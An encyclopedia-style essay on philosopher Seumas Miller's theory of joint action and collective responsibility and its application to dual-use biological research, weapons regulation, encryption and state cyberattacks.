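# Seumas Miller on dual-use technology, autonomous weapons and AI security ethics

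## Miller's theory of joint action, institutions and responsibility, 1992 to 2015

Seumas Miller is an applied philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Canberra. He writes about policing, war, corruption, dangerous research and security technology, and about the theory of social action behind them. Charles Sturt made him its foundation professor of philosophy in 1994. In 2000 he founded a centre for applied philosophy and public ethics there under the Australian Research Council's special research centres scheme, and directed it until 2007. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, where he is a Distinguished Research Fellow, also lists a professorship at the Australian National University from 2003 to 2011 and a research post at TU Delft. From 2016 to 2021 he was principal investigator on a European Research Council Advanced Grant on counter-terrorism ethics. Charles Sturt's staff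 page, *Seumas Miller*, lists more than 250 articles and 22 books, including *Moral Foundations of Social Institutions* (2010), *Shooting to Kill* (2016), *Institutional Corruption* (2017) and, with Terry Bossomaier, *Ethics of Cybersecurity* (2022). His *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* appeared in 2018.

Much of this work concerns who is responsible when an army destroys a town or a bank collapses and no single person caused it. Miller holds that the people who acted together are responsible for the result, each individually but jointly with the others. He rejects both blaming the army or the bank as though it were a person and concluding that nobody in particular is responsible. Whether this view is right depends on what it means to act together, so he starts with that question.

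### Joint action and collective ends

Miller first published his collective end theory of joint action in 1992. According to the theory, people act jointly when each does a part in order to bring about a single state of affairs, their collective end, and each aims at it only because the others do too. Two men lifting a piano onto a truck perform a joint action, as do a couple dancing, tradesmen building a house and a gang burgling a house. Millions of Australians get out of bed at about the same time each morning, but they do not act jointly because they have no collective end in doing so.

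Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, restates the definition for two people, A and B, who do x and y in a situation s. They act jointly if and only if five conditions hold for some end e:

1. Both act intentionally: in s, A does x and B does y.
2. Each acts on condition that the other does. A does x if and only if A believes that B has done y, is doing it or will do it, and the same goes for B with respect to x.
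3. Each acts for the same end: A does x in order to realise e, and B does y in order to realise e.
4. A and B mutually and truly believe that A does x and B does y, whether in the past, present or future.
5. A and B mutually and truly believe that conditions 2 and 3 hold.

A and B have a mutual true belief that p when p is true, both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. The "if and only if" in condition 2 holds only relative to e. For example, a mover who also wants the exercise may try to lift his end of the piano whether or not his partner turns up. And if he gives up on getting the piano onto the truck, his partner's lifting no longer gives him a reason to lift.

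Miller deliberately speaks of ends rather than intentions. *Joint Epistemic Action* (Miller 2018) argues that a poor marksman who fires at a distant clay pigeon has hitting it as his end but does not intend to hit it, because he expects to miss. Someone who idly raises an arm does so intentionally but has no end in view. The theory also requires little of each participant's intentions. When two movers lift something together, each has to intend only his own lifting and merely has beliefs about his partner's. In Michael Bratman's rival account, each participant intends that *we* do the thing, and so intends the other's part as well. Miller calls this feature controversial in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Social Institutions*, because the other person's action is under that person's control.

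The piano shows why the ends have to depend on each other. Neither man can get it onto the truck alone, so neither has that end unless the other has it. In Miller's notation, A(e) and B(e) are interdependent, and one state of affairs, the piano's being on the truck, realises both. The case is different if two soldiers under fire from an armed drone see it at the same moment and both shoot at it. They have the same end in a fairly strong sense, because one event, the destruction of the drone, would give each of them what he wants. But either could bring it down alone, and each would still want it down if the other ran away. Because their ends do not depend on each other, the soldiers have no collective end and, on Miller's theory, are not acting jointly.

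The line is less sharp in practice. Miller allows that ends can be interdependent even when one person could reach the end alone, but only with difficulty, and there is no exact threshold for how much difficulty is enough. He also allows that people sometimes act jointly while only hoping that the others will do their part, or even while thinking that they probably won't. That last case violates the belief conditions as he states them. The five conditions fit two men at a piano better than they fit conspirators who doubt each other, so it is probably best to read them as describing the central case.

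### From teams to organisations

Miller extends his account of joint action from two men lifting a piano to an army or a company by treating larger joint actions as made up of smaller ones. His example is a cybersecurity department facing malware that exploits a flaw in the system. The threat intelligence team gathers warnings and passes them on, the incident response team limits the damage, and the engineering team patches the flaw. The members of each team act jointly towards that team's own collective end. Each of these three joint actions is necessary to contain the attack, and together they are sufficient. They therefore make up a fourth, higher-level joint action whose collective end is to contain the attack. Each team's work is a single contribution to it, much as one man's lifting is to moving the piano. In the encyclopedia entry's military example, a mortar squad destroys gun emplacements,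 pilots give air cover and infantry take the ground, all to win one battle.

Only the people in this structure act. "The engineering team patched the flaw" is shorthand for what the engineers did together. Miller admits in a footnote that he has simplified, since one person's work is rarely strictly necessary in a real organisation. Usually some threshold set of contributions is necessary, and the boundaries of that set are vague. The members' ends are still interdependent, because nobody in a department of five hundred could contain the attack alone. But we can no longer assume that each person's contribution made the difference, and ordinary ideas about responsibility rely quite heavily on that assumption.

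The philosopher Michael Skerker asks whether a member of a group engaged in layered joint action is responsible for her own act, her sub-group's, the whole organisation's, or some combination of these, and how far this depends on what she knew. Miller's theory suggests that her responsibility depends on her ends. An engineer who patches the flaw to help contain the attack is party to both her team's joint action and the larger one, while an engineer who has never heard of the attack is party only to her team's.

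### Joint moral responsibility

Pekka Mäkelä, a Finnish philosopher who has written with Miller, describes the ordinary case of individual responsibility in *Collective Responsibility* (2013). Mäkelä says that someone is morally responsible for a wrong if she does it intentionally, knows that it is wrong and acts without coercion. Three principles accompany these conditions: she made a difference to the harm, she could have prevented it, and she is not responsible for what another agent does unless she induced or forced that agent to do it.

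These principles can easily fail to make a lookout responsible for a burglary, since he took nothing, could have been replaced, and forced nobody to break in. Under the collective end theory, he is jointly responsible with the others for the burglary itself, not just for keeping watch, because he acted so that the gang would get the jewellery, an end they all shared and knew they shared. Miller and Mäkelä (2005) state the general view in *The collectivist approach to collective moral responsibility*, where they define collective responsibility as joint responsibility borne by individuals. Miller devoted a paper to this view, *Collective Moral Responsibility: An Individualist Account* (2006).

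This partly answers an old objection. The philosopher H. D. Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948 because it blames people for what others have done. On Miller's account, people are responsible for a joint outcome only if it was also their own end. The account is less help in deciding how much blame each person deserves. The lookout and the planner are jointly responsible for the same burglary but may deserve very different amounts of blame, and a court cannot work out those amounts from the fact that they are jointly responsible.

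The word "responsible" also has several senses. Suppose the engineers' patch contains an error and knocks a hospital's records offline. The patch is causally responsible for the outage, as a storm can be responsible for a flood. Moral responsibility belongs only to people, for what they do or fail to do. Institutional responsibility comes with a role. The engineers had a duty to test the patch because testing patches is their job, and they may have legal duties on the same basis. Before the outage, they had a prospective responsibility to see that the patch was safe, like the lifeguard in Mäkelä's example, who must see that nobody drowns. Afterwards, the question is whether they are retrospectively responsible for what they did or failed to do.

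Miller also separates responsibility from blame. If the engineers knew the risk but installed the patch because the malware was about to wipe the same records permanently, they are responsible for the outage but did the right thing. Mäkelä ties the two more closely by defining retrospective moral responsibility as deserving praise or blame. One of Miller's main replies to his critics depends on this difference.

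### Joint epistemic action

People also act together to find things out, which Miller calls joint epistemic action. *Joint epistemic action and collective moral responsibility* (2015) is about its link with responsibility. Two people solving a crossword together are one example. *Collective Responsibility, Epistemic Action and Climate Change* gives another, a team of scientists looking for the cause of climate change. Miller's fullest example is a murder investigation. A forensics officer works out whose blood is on the victim while other detectives do their own parts, all with the same ultimate end of learning who the murderer is. None of them could learn this alone, or at least not easily, so each has the end only if the others do. The structure is the same as in the piano example, except that the shared end is knowledge rather than a loaded truck. The parts include mental acts, such as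 judgements, and ordinary behaviour, such as collecting samples and sending messages.

*Shared Epistemic Responsibility* attributes to Miller the claim that groups can be jointly morally responsible for reaching false conclusions, or for communicating information that has bad consequences. This clearly applies to scientists whose joint results other people could turn into weapons. Miller also applies the idea to LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, a benchmark interest rate calculated from figures that banks submitted. He treats the benchmark as a joint epistemic product on which the whole market relied. Rigging it was therefore institutional corruption as well as fraud between traders, because it damaged something that competitors had to share in order to compete.

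All this assumes that a judgement is something a person does and can answer for, which philosophers dispute. Miller cites a series of papers from the late 1990s in which Mark Thomas Walker and Christian Stern argued over whether judgement is voluntary. If detectives cannot help what they conclude once they have the evidence, they would be responsible only for how they gathered and checked it, which is still a good deal of responsibility but less than Miller wants.

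### Institutions and the duties of roles

Layered joint action is morally neutral in itself, since a gang can be as well organised as a hospital. Miller uses "organisation" for the bare structure and "institution" for one with a moral side, which it has mainly because of the ends it serves. In *Moral Foundations of Social Institutions*, he argues that institutions are joint enterprises whose collective ends are collective goods. These ends are, or ought to be, knowledge for universities, security for police services, and an adequate supply of decent housing at a reasonable price for the housing industry. Because the theory includes the ends institutions ought to have, Miller can say that a police service which mostly extorts money is failing as a police service.

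On this theory, the duties of particular jobs derive from people's needs, such as food, shelter, healthcare, security and education. Unlike wishes, needs are objective and limited, and a person whose needs go unmet suffers harm, which gives others an obligation to act. No individual can meet the combined needs of a community, so the obligation falls on people jointly. In modern societies they meet it mainly through institutions. The people who hold roles in those institutions therefore have duties and rights that derive from the good the institution provides. A police officer may arrest an offender partly because arrests serve the community's security. Because morality requires these goods, the duties of a role are usually moral duties too, beyond the terms of an employment contract.

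Other moral principles limit what a role permits. The rule against taking innocent life applies to a police officer no matter how much security a killing might bring. The derivation also yields duties about equipment. An army has a duty to give its personnel robots for disarming mines, and they have a duty to use them. Miller later asked, on the same basis, whether a machine could itself hold a role.

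John Searle, a philosopher of language and mind, argues instead that an institution exists because people collectively accept rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", and that their acceptance creates the rights and duties of a role. Miller responds with the example of a surgeon who skilfully transplants hearts in a country where transplants are illegal. She has no institutional right to operate, yet she can do what surgeons do, and her patients need the hearts whether or not anyone accepts a rule about it. So acceptance cannot be the only source of a surgeon's rights and duties. Searle objects that the concept of a right may make no sense outside an institution, and Miller reports this objection in the encyclopedia entry without answering it. Starting from needs and harm weakens the objection but does not remove it, because Miller also bases the duty to arrest on the victim's moral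 right to protection, and Searle denies that such a right could come before any institution.

A simpler and more damaging objection is that many people in organisations work only for the pay and do not have the collective end at all. If joint responsibility depends on shared ends, these people do not bear it. Miller says that a collective end can be implicit in what people do, or lie dormant for years, without anyone putting it into words. This accounts for a nurse who never thinks about public health, but not for a clerk who doesn't care about the collective end. The clerk still has institutional responsibility because the duties of his role bind him whatever his motive, but that responsibility then comes from his role, whereas Miller's theory bases it on joint action. Bratman builds such indifference into his account of institutions in a 2022 book. He describes a "kernel" of members who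 intend that everyone should follow the rules, and a "penumbra" of others who follow them because of the kernel, for instance from fear of sanctions.

### The dispute with collectivists

Miller, as an individualist, disagrees with philosophers who think that "we intend to win the war" expresses an attitude that no set of "I intend" statements can capture. Searle places an irreducible "we-intention" in each participant's mind, though Miller still counts him in the individualist tradition in *A Teleological Account of Institutions*, the first chapter of the 2010 book. Margaret Gilbert goes further, holding that people who act together form a "plural subject" with a joint commitment to intend something as a body. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, she therefore reads "We did something horrible" as a statement about what we did together, which need not break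 down into statements about each of us.

Miller argues against both largely on grounds of simplicity. In *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, he calls we-intentions neither desirable nor necessary, because collective ends already explain joint action. That argument is good only if the simpler theory explains as much, and Gilbert thinks it doesn't. On her view, joint action by itself creates rights and duties between the participants, which Miller denies. If two men are carrying a piano and one lets go without warning, his partner surely has a complaint. This seems to support Gilbert, though Miller could trace the complaint to the ordinary duty not to injure people.

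Christian List and Philip Pettit argue for group agents from the way committees decide, and David Copp uses a similar example. A university grants tenure only for excellence in research, teaching and service. Three committee members assess a candidate whom Miller calls Borderline, and each finds excellence in only two areas, though not the same two:

| Member | Research | Teaching | Service | Tenure? |
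|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Borderline loses three to nil if the members vote directly on tenure, but gets tenure if they vote on each area and draw the conclusion from those votes. Collectivists infer that a committee which votes area by area reasons in its own right, because it reaches a verdict that none of its members holds.

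Miller's reply draws on his analysis of elections. People who vote for Jones do not aim at Smith's victory, but everyone who votes in good faith shares the collective end that whoever gets the most votes should win. The result can therefore be one that some or all of the voters did not want. The committee members likewise share the end of settling the case by their procedure. On Miller's account, they only vote and reason individually from premises to a conclusion. This seems right about the reasoning, but it leaves the status of the verdict more open than Miller suggests. After an area-by-area vote, it is true that "the committee judged Borderline excellent in all three areas", even though none of A, B and C made that judgement. An individualist has to say that the verdict is the output of a procedure, which the members agree to treat as a judgement although nobody actually made it.

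As Ludwig (2007) presents it in *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents*, Copp's argument from such cases is that we sometimes rightly blame a group when it would be a mistake to blame its members, and that this makes sense only if the group is an agent over and above them. Suppose the committee's only available procedure is flawed and Borderline suffers an injustice. On this argument, somebody must be to blame, and it must be the committee because the members only followed the rules.

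Miller replies that the members could have refused to take part. If refusing would have been worse, perhaps because the procedure treats most candidates justly, then they chose the lesser evil. They are still jointly responsible for wronging Borderline, since they accepted the procedure and used it, but they are not culpable. Copp's argument works only if someone is culpable for the wrong, and Miller denies that someone is culpable for every wrong. This will be hard to accept for anyone who wants to blame somebody for what a company does even when each employee has a decent excuse.

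In a joint paper, Miller and Mäkelä criticise Gilbert, Pettit and Russell Hardin, and propose joint responsibility as the alternative to blaming the group as a single entity. Mäkelä has since argued that even if some groups are agents, as collectivists claim, it is unfair to hold them morally responsible, just as it is unfair to hold children morally responsible although they are agents. Because of the way group agents are made up, he argues, they necessarily lack the kind of autonomy and control that would make blaming them fair. A company's ability to act therefore does not show that the company itself, as distinct from its people, can deserve blame.

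Copp has not conceded, and replies to Ludwig and Miller in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012). Botting defends Copp's position in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis* (2011), but considers it fairly weak, so individualists could accept it without giving up their method or their ordinary intuitions about individual responsibility.

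## The ethics of dual-use research, 2007 to 2018

Scientists working together may produce knowledge that others can use to kill. Miller and the bioethicist Michael Selgelid examined this problem in a 2006 report for a national security unit in the Australian prime minister's department. They published it as an article, *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007), and then as a short book of the same title (2008).

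### The mousepox dilemma

Miller and Selgelid define dual-use research as research that people can use for harm as well as for good. It puts even well-meaning scientists in a difficult position, because others might misuse their work. A thief might steal a pathogen from the laboratory, or a government might build a weapons programme on a published result.

An Australian experiment in 2001 prompted the debate. Scientists trying to develop an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice accidentally produced a far more lethal strain of mousepox. It killed every vaccinated mouse and 60% of the mice with genetic resistance, according to *Dual-use decision making*, which cites Miller and Selgelid on the danger. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and vaccination was then the only defence against smallpox. A terrorist group with access to smallpox might try to make it resistant to vaccines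 in the same way.

Miller and Selgelid say that there was good reason to do this research and good reason not to, but that arguably nobody could realistically have predicted the result. If so, the scientists faced a dilemma only after the experiment, when they had to decide whether to publish.

Miller and Selgelid's 2007 definition is still in use. *Consent and its discontents* (2025) applies it to UK Biobank, where the people who approve access to the data face the dilemma along with the researchers. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025), a paper about Latin America, describes the problem in much the same terms.

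*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, which is about synthetic biology, quotes the definition as typical of prevailing thinking and objects to its picture of a "piece" of research. The objection has some force, because a result is rarely dangerous by itself. To misuse the mousepox paper, someone would need skill, a motive and smallpox, which officially exists in only two facilities. Miller later widened the definition to include an ongoing programme of research, and his theory treats science as many layered joint actions, so he hardly thinks of results as isolated objects. But regulators usually have to approve or reject a particular proposal or paper, and to do that they need to treat it as a piece.

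### How to weigh the danger

Miller and Selgelid suggest a crude measure of danger, which multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. They warn that the probabilities are unreliable, partly because terrorists, scientists and security officials all respond to one another.

The psychologist Michael Smithson works through some of the consequences in Rappert and Selgelid (2013), *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, an edited volume. In one of his examples, he scores three policies from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

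| | Leave research free | Regulate it | Prohibit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody misuses the result | 1 | 0.99 | 0.6933 |
| Somebody misuses it | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6933 |

Freedom scores 0.01 higher than regulation if nobody misuses the result and 0.1 lower if somebody does. So freedom is the better policy only if the odds against misuse are higher than 10 to 1. Prohibition is best if the odds are lower than 2 to 1, and regulation is best in between. But if experts can say only that the odds against misuse are between 5 to 1 and 50 to 1, we can't use the calculation to decide whether to regulate.

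A single probability can also hide what the danger depends on. *Dual-use decision making* is about relational and positional issues, and the mousepox case raises many of them. The mousepox paper is much more dangerous if several groups hold smallpox than if nobody does. Miller and Selgelid's approach can account for this because they want analysts to consider terrorists' abilities, opportunities and motives. The danger of a result can therefore change after publication, when nobody can withdraw it.

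They prefer to look for an option that avoids the trade-off, an approach they call designing-in ethics. For example, a journal might publish a finding without the details needed to repeat it, and give those details only to scientists with security clearance. They admit that this often won't work, because the general idea may be all that a skilled reader needs.

### Who should decide

Miller and Selgelid begin with a strong presumption in favour of scientific freedom. They regard free inquiry as a human right that people exercise together, by communicating, arguing and testing each other's claims. The university is the institution that embodies this right, so governments shouldn't stop its research merely because the results would be politically awkward, just as they shouldn't stop judges from reaching decisions that hurt the economy. The right to life can override free inquiry, but a censor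 would have to show a high risk that the specific finding would be misused.

They then compare five systems of control:

| Option | Who decides whether research goes ahead | Who decides on publication | Compulsory licences, training and staff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual autonomy | The researcher | Researchers and editors | No |
| 2. Institutional control | The institution | Researchers and editors | No |
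| 3. Institutions plus government regulation | The institution | Researchers and editors | Yes |
| 4. Independent authority | The authority | The authority | Yes |
| 5. Government control | The government | The government | Yes |

In options 2 and 3, the entries for publication describe universities. Companies and government laboratories would decide for themselves what to release.

Miller and Selgelid reject option 1 because scientists have a record of misconduct, gain from publishing, and are not security experts. The editors who published the mousepox paper could not have judged its risk properly, since details of the possible spread of smallpox from old Soviet stocks were secret. The same argument applies to the US National Research Council's 2004 recommendation that scientists govern publication themselves. Option 2 adds rules on physical safety but does too little about security and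 has no advantage over option 3. Option 5 gives the final say to governments, which tend to overvalue security and may want to keep their own weapons-related work secret.

They do not choose between options 3 and 4, and say that both first need to be designed in more detail. Their own arguments seem to support option 4 over option 3, at least for publication. In universities, option 3 leaves decisions about publication to researchers and editors, who they say lack both the secret information and the incentive to hold back. However, an authority that can forbid publication after the work is done may drive scientists away from important subjects, including research on defences. That is a serious drawback, but it is a reason to limit how often the authority intervenes rather than to leave the decision with editors.

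The virologist Ian Ramshaw objects that censorship comes too late, because the literature already holds enough to help anyone set on causing devastation. Miller and Selgelid reply that future findings may be worse, and that information buried in the literature is less dangerous than a book explaining how to use it as a weapon. They also separate first-tier findings, which someone could use directly to cause harm, from second-tier findings, which would need much more research first. Only first-tier findings might need censorship, though the difference between the tiers is one of degree.

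### Responsibility for what others do

In his own chapter in the 2013 volume, Miller asks what scientists owe to the victims of people who misuse their results. He starts from the No Means to Harm principle, which says that one should not "foreseeably (whether intentionally or unintentionally)" give other people "the means to intentionally do great harm". The principle assumes that what one provides is a means to great harm and that the recipients will do such harm if they get the chance. It is not absolute, since it is permissible to give guns to the police.

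The second assumption makes the principle hard to apply. The principle clearly forbids handing a pathogen to a known terrorist, but a scientist who publishes a paper makes it available to everyone, and nearly all of its readers are harmless. Whether the principle applies then depends on how likely it is that a dangerous reader will act, which brings back the problem of uncertain probabilities. Miller accepts that applying the principle is therefore often a matter of judgement.

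Dual-use research also poses a difficulty for Miller's theory of joint responsibility, which starts from shared ends, because virologists and a terrorist who reads their paper have no end in common. He responds that people are jointly responsible for the foreseeable outcomes of what they do together, as well as for its end. If somebody else directly causes the harm, the scientists' responsibility may be smaller, but it does not necessarily disappear. They may have none if the harm is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's actions.

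This seems roughly right, but it makes the theory less precise, because Miller gives no measure of how much an intervening wrongdoer reduces the scientists' responsibility. He does say that in many dual-use cases their fault is a failure to take adequate precautions. That is easier to assess, because we can ask what precautions they could have taken and don't have to work out their share of responsibility for a massacre. By contrast, scientists who join a weapons programme share the end of producing weapons and are directly responsible for the weapons' existence.

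Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, examines whether anything could justify scientific isolationism, which is roughly the view that scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally appraising the likely uses. Many scientists would say that their job is to make discoveries and that others should worry about the uses. Miller has to reject isolationism because he thinks that scientists have a responsibility as human beings not to provide the means for great harm.

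But a more modest division of moral labour fits his work quite well. Miller and Selgelid leave scientific questions to scientists, security questions to security experts and the effects of an attack to public health experts. If a competent authority has reviewed a project with advice from all three groups, a scientist who follows its ruling has surely done most of what morality requires. Isolationism is much harder to defend where no such authority exists, or where the scientist knows of a danger the authority has missed.

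### Restraint as a collective-action problem

Even scientists who accept this responsibility may find it costly to act on. Miller describes several collective-action problems, in which competition gives each party a reason to do what is worse for everyone. One concerns commercial firms. Suppose companies A and B could each run the same risky experiment, and that the danger to the public outweighs any benefit. The payoffs below are invented, and count only what each company gains or loses:

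| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 6 |
| A goes ahead | A: 6, B: −4 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B holds back, A does better by going ahead, because it gets the market to itself. If B goes ahead, A still does better by going ahead, because it loses 1 instead of 4. B can reason the same way. Both companies then run the experiment and end up worse off than if neither had, since each has paid for the research and competition has removed the profit. The public also bears the danger.

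Miller expects commercial interest to skew managers' judgement in borderline cases, especially if they think a rival is less scrupulous. The scientists may accept the No Means to Harm principle and still have no say, because they are employees.

Company A might argue that its restraint would have protected nobody, because B would have run the experiment anyway. Miller can answer with another of his examples, in which five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies. All five are fully responsible, even though no single wound was necessary or sufficient for his death. Likewise, neither A nor B is excused by what the other would have done.

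Blame alone won't change the payoffs, but a regulator could change them by imposing fines. In this example, a fine of 7 for going ahead would make restraint the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. Similar regulation could work for university scientists, who compete for status and funding. Regulating competition between countries is much harder, because each government wants its own science to stay ahead and no enforceable international law restrains them all.

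Michael Polanyi, a scientist and philosopher, argued that scientists coordinate best when each is free to follow his own inclinations. If he is right, scientists who publish openly should stay ahead of those who work in secret on weapons. Miller points out that a well-qualified group of weapons scientists could overtake the open scientists by reading everything they publish and sharing nothing in return.

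### Defining dual use and defending ignorance

In *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018), Miller extends the argument beyond biology. He first considers three definitions, on which research or technology is dual-use if people can use it for both:

1. military and civilian purposes;
2. beneficial purposes and harmful ones that involve weapons of mass destruction;
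3. beneficial purposes and harmful ones that either involve weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction, or aim at large-scale harm without necessarily involving weapons.

The first definition makes the wrong distinction. A company that secretly spread a disease to sell the vaccine would have a harmful civilian purpose, while an army that developed protection against a disease might have a good military one. The second is too narrow to cover the gain-of-function research that worries Miller, which makes a dangerous pathogen spread more easily between people. Such a pathogen could kill huge numbers of people even if nobody turned it into a weapon or had a military purpose.

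Miller therefore prefers the third definition, though only as a preliminary one. The definition has to mention scale, since otherwise nearly everything would count as dual-use. Farmers use machetes, but killers also used them in the Rwandan genocide. In 2013 Miller also required the research to offer a new means of harm, which rules out baseball bats.

The book's most provocative claim is that there ought to be some collective ignorance of science, at least among the general public. If knowledge of how to cause a catastrophe is dangerous, it may be better for most people not to have it, and in some cases for nobody to acquire it. This claim follows fairly directly from the No Means to Harm principle and is hard to deny in extreme cases. Miller and Selgelid had earlier imagined an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, and thought it indefensible to publish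 the method before a vaccine or treatment was widely available.

Collective ignorance is hard to maintain, however, because a single leak can end it and everyone who knows the secret has the usual reasons to publish. It also makes experts harder to hold to account, because outsiders can't check a danger they aren't allowed to understand. These problems don't refute Miller's claim, but they suggest that collective ignorance is practical only for a few findings, and often only for a while.

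### The web of prevention

No single measure is enough, so Miller argues for a "web of prevention", an integrated set of regulations for which many people and institutions are jointly responsible. The International Committee of the Red Cross introduced the phrase in 2002 (Husbands 2014, *Responsibilities or Requirements*). Miller discusses measures including secure laboratories, licences, training, staff checks and limits on publication. Each covers gaps in the others. Training, for example, can help an honest scientist notice a danger but doesn't stop a determined criminal, so staff checks are also needed.

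In the chapter *Chemical industry*, Miller and Jonas Feltes argue that weapons programmes are not dual-use, even when their purpose is defensive, because the designers of a weapon intend it in the first instance to cause harm. Research on how chemical weapons work might be dual-use if its only aim is to design protective clothing, but an inspector can't easily verify an aim. Miller and Selgelid had suggested looking at quantities, since an army planning an attack needs more of an agent than a laboratory testing protection does. They admitted that this test may fail for biological agents.

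In the nuclear chapter, Miller and Behnam Taebi find collective-action problems in that industry too. Nuclear power can provide cheap electricity to people with no obvious alternative, but the same science produced the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the chapter on cyber-technology, Miller and Terry Bossomaier treat computer viruses, autonomous robots and encryption as dual-use. Miller counts cyberweapons among weapons of mass destruction, and notes that a virus could kill by disabling hospital life-support systems. That label seems too strong for most viruses, though not for the worst imaginable ones. He and Bossomaier extend the web of prevention to cybersecurity in *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility* (2024).

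Miller wrote the biology chapter alone. In it, he argues that regulators need to define dangerous agents by what they do instead of relying on lists of known ones, because scientists can now build pathogens from scratch and a new pathogen won't be on any list.

### The bird flu controversy

Experiments on H5N1 bird flu were a harder test of these ideas than mousepox. Scientists in the United States and the Netherlands created a highly transmissible strain of the virus, though it was less deadly than ordinary H5N1. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, say that such gain-of-function experiments crystallised the dispute over dual-use research. Here the danger was foreseeable before the work began, so the No Means to Harm principle applies to the decision to do the research as well as the decision to publish it.

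Miller notes in a 2013 chapter that supporters justified the research as a way to develop vaccines, while opponents said it was unlikely to produce any. If the opponents were right, the main reason for doing it disappears, and so does most of the dilemma. The two sides could therefore agree completely about ethics and still disagree about the experiment. An ethicist can't settle whether the research would lead to vaccines, and the virologists who can judge that best may want to do the research.

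Miller says that scientists might need to publish first-tier findings in a form that prevents readers from repeating the experiments. He notes that the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity at one point recommended this for the bird flu work. But he calls censorship an extremely difficult question and says it is not obvious who should have the final say. Miller's caution does not necessarily reflect the views of Selgelid, who has written separately on these subjects in *Governance of dual-use research* (2009) and in a 2016 analysis of gain-of-function research that Miller cites.

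The case also shows a limit of Miller's definition of dual use, which excludes accidents, even one as large as Chernobyl, because it requires a second person who intends harm. A transmissible flu strain could also start a pandemic by escaping from a laboratory. The laboratory safety rules in his web of prevention would help prevent an escape, but the No Means to Harm principle would not. A committee that asked only whether someone might misuse the virus could approve an experiment that was too dangerous to do because the virus might escape.

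## Cybersecurity, surveillance and facial recognition, 2008 to 2024

Miller's question about scientists also arises for people who build and use computer systems. They work together, often without meeting, and what they produce can harm people none of them had in mind. Miller took up the subject with John Weckert, a philosopher of computing at Charles Sturt, while still working with Selgelid on dual-use research.

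### Information systems and built-in values

In *Collective Responsibility and Information and Communication Technology*, Miller and Weckert (2008) point out that philosophers writing about collective responsibility had looked almost entirely at outward behaviour, such as damaging the environment. Hardly anyone had asked who is responsible for the knowledge that people acquire and spread together. The chapter applies Miller's theory of joint action to storing, sending and retrieving knowledge by computer.

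Suppose a clerk enters a wrong date of birth in a police database, a programmer's software fails to catch the error, and an officer arrests the wrong man. On Miller's theory, only the people can be morally responsible for the mistake, even though it is natural to say that the computer got it wrong. The clerk, the programmer and the officer all contribute to a system whose purpose is to keep accurate police records, so they are jointly responsible for the records' accuracy.

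The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that technologies affect the decisions people make with them, as a search engine does by ranking what its users see. An officer who sees "match" on a screen is under some pressure to believe it. Miller can hold the designers partly responsible for that pressure, at least if they could have foreseen it.

*Designing in Ethics* (2017), which Miller edited with Jeroen van den Hoven and Thomas Pogge, claims that designers can build values into technologies and institutions. A phone that erases itself after ten wrong passcodes, for example, has privacy built into it, but the same feature can protect a murderer's accomplices. After Syed Farook killed fourteen people in San Bernardino in 2015, the FBI asked Apple to remove the ten-attempt limit from his iPhone. Apple refused, and a third party eventually unlocked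 the phone. Someone still has to decide how much the privacy built into a phone should count against a criminal investigation.

Miller and Bossomaier try to decide this for encryption. They describe how European police read messages on EncroChat phones, which criminal networks used. The police apparently planted malware that copied the messages before they were encrypted. The operation led to more than 700 arrests in the UK. A backdoor key for the police would have been riskier because, as cryptographers agree, it would make everyone's encryption easier to break.

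In a 2024 lecture on the book he wrote with Bossomaier, Miller denies that there is a basic moral right to very strong encryption. But he thinks such encryption is justified for dissidents under authoritarian governments, or where cybercrime is a severe threat, or where police have other adequate means. The EncroChat case suggests that police often have such means. But software that scans messages before encryption could run on every phone, and a government could use it to look for dissidents as easily as for images of child abuse.

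### Cyberattacks and dirty hands

In a 2016 chapter, Miller asked whether states' attacks on one another's computers are war, crime or covert political action. The answer matters because each has its own rules. Under just war theory, the traditional account of when a country may fight and how, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, but war must be a last resort. When dealing with crime, however, police have to arrest suspects and prove their guilt.

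Miller and Bossomaier restate the argument with several cases. When Israel disabled Syria's air defences by a cyberattack just before bombing a nuclear facility, the cyberattack was part of an act of war. By contrast, the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia temporarily blocked computer networks, but nobody died, Russia denied responsibility and NATO did not declare war. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyberwar, sets the threshold for war by injury, death and physical destruction. Miller and Bossomaier think that damage to data or institutions could also be bad enough to justify war. But between nuclear powers, they would set the threshold so high that a cyberattack might never reach it.

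Treating the attacks as crimes doesn't work well either. American investigators can't seize computers from a Chinese army building, and no international court can make China hand them over. Miller and Bossomaier therefore classify most cyberattacks between states, especially between nuclear powers and their allies, as covert political action. The attacker wants to weaken an enemy while plausibly denying responsibility, so that neither side has to go to war.

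Such attacks usually involve what philosophers call dirty hands, which means doing something wrong in itself, and typically illegal, for the sake of a greater good. In one of the book's examples, state A answers a lethal cyberattack by opening the floodgates of a dam in state B, and innocent villagers drown. Calling this a case of dirty hands does not justify it. A's officials still have to show that they had sufficient reason to act, and even if they did, the villagers were wronged.

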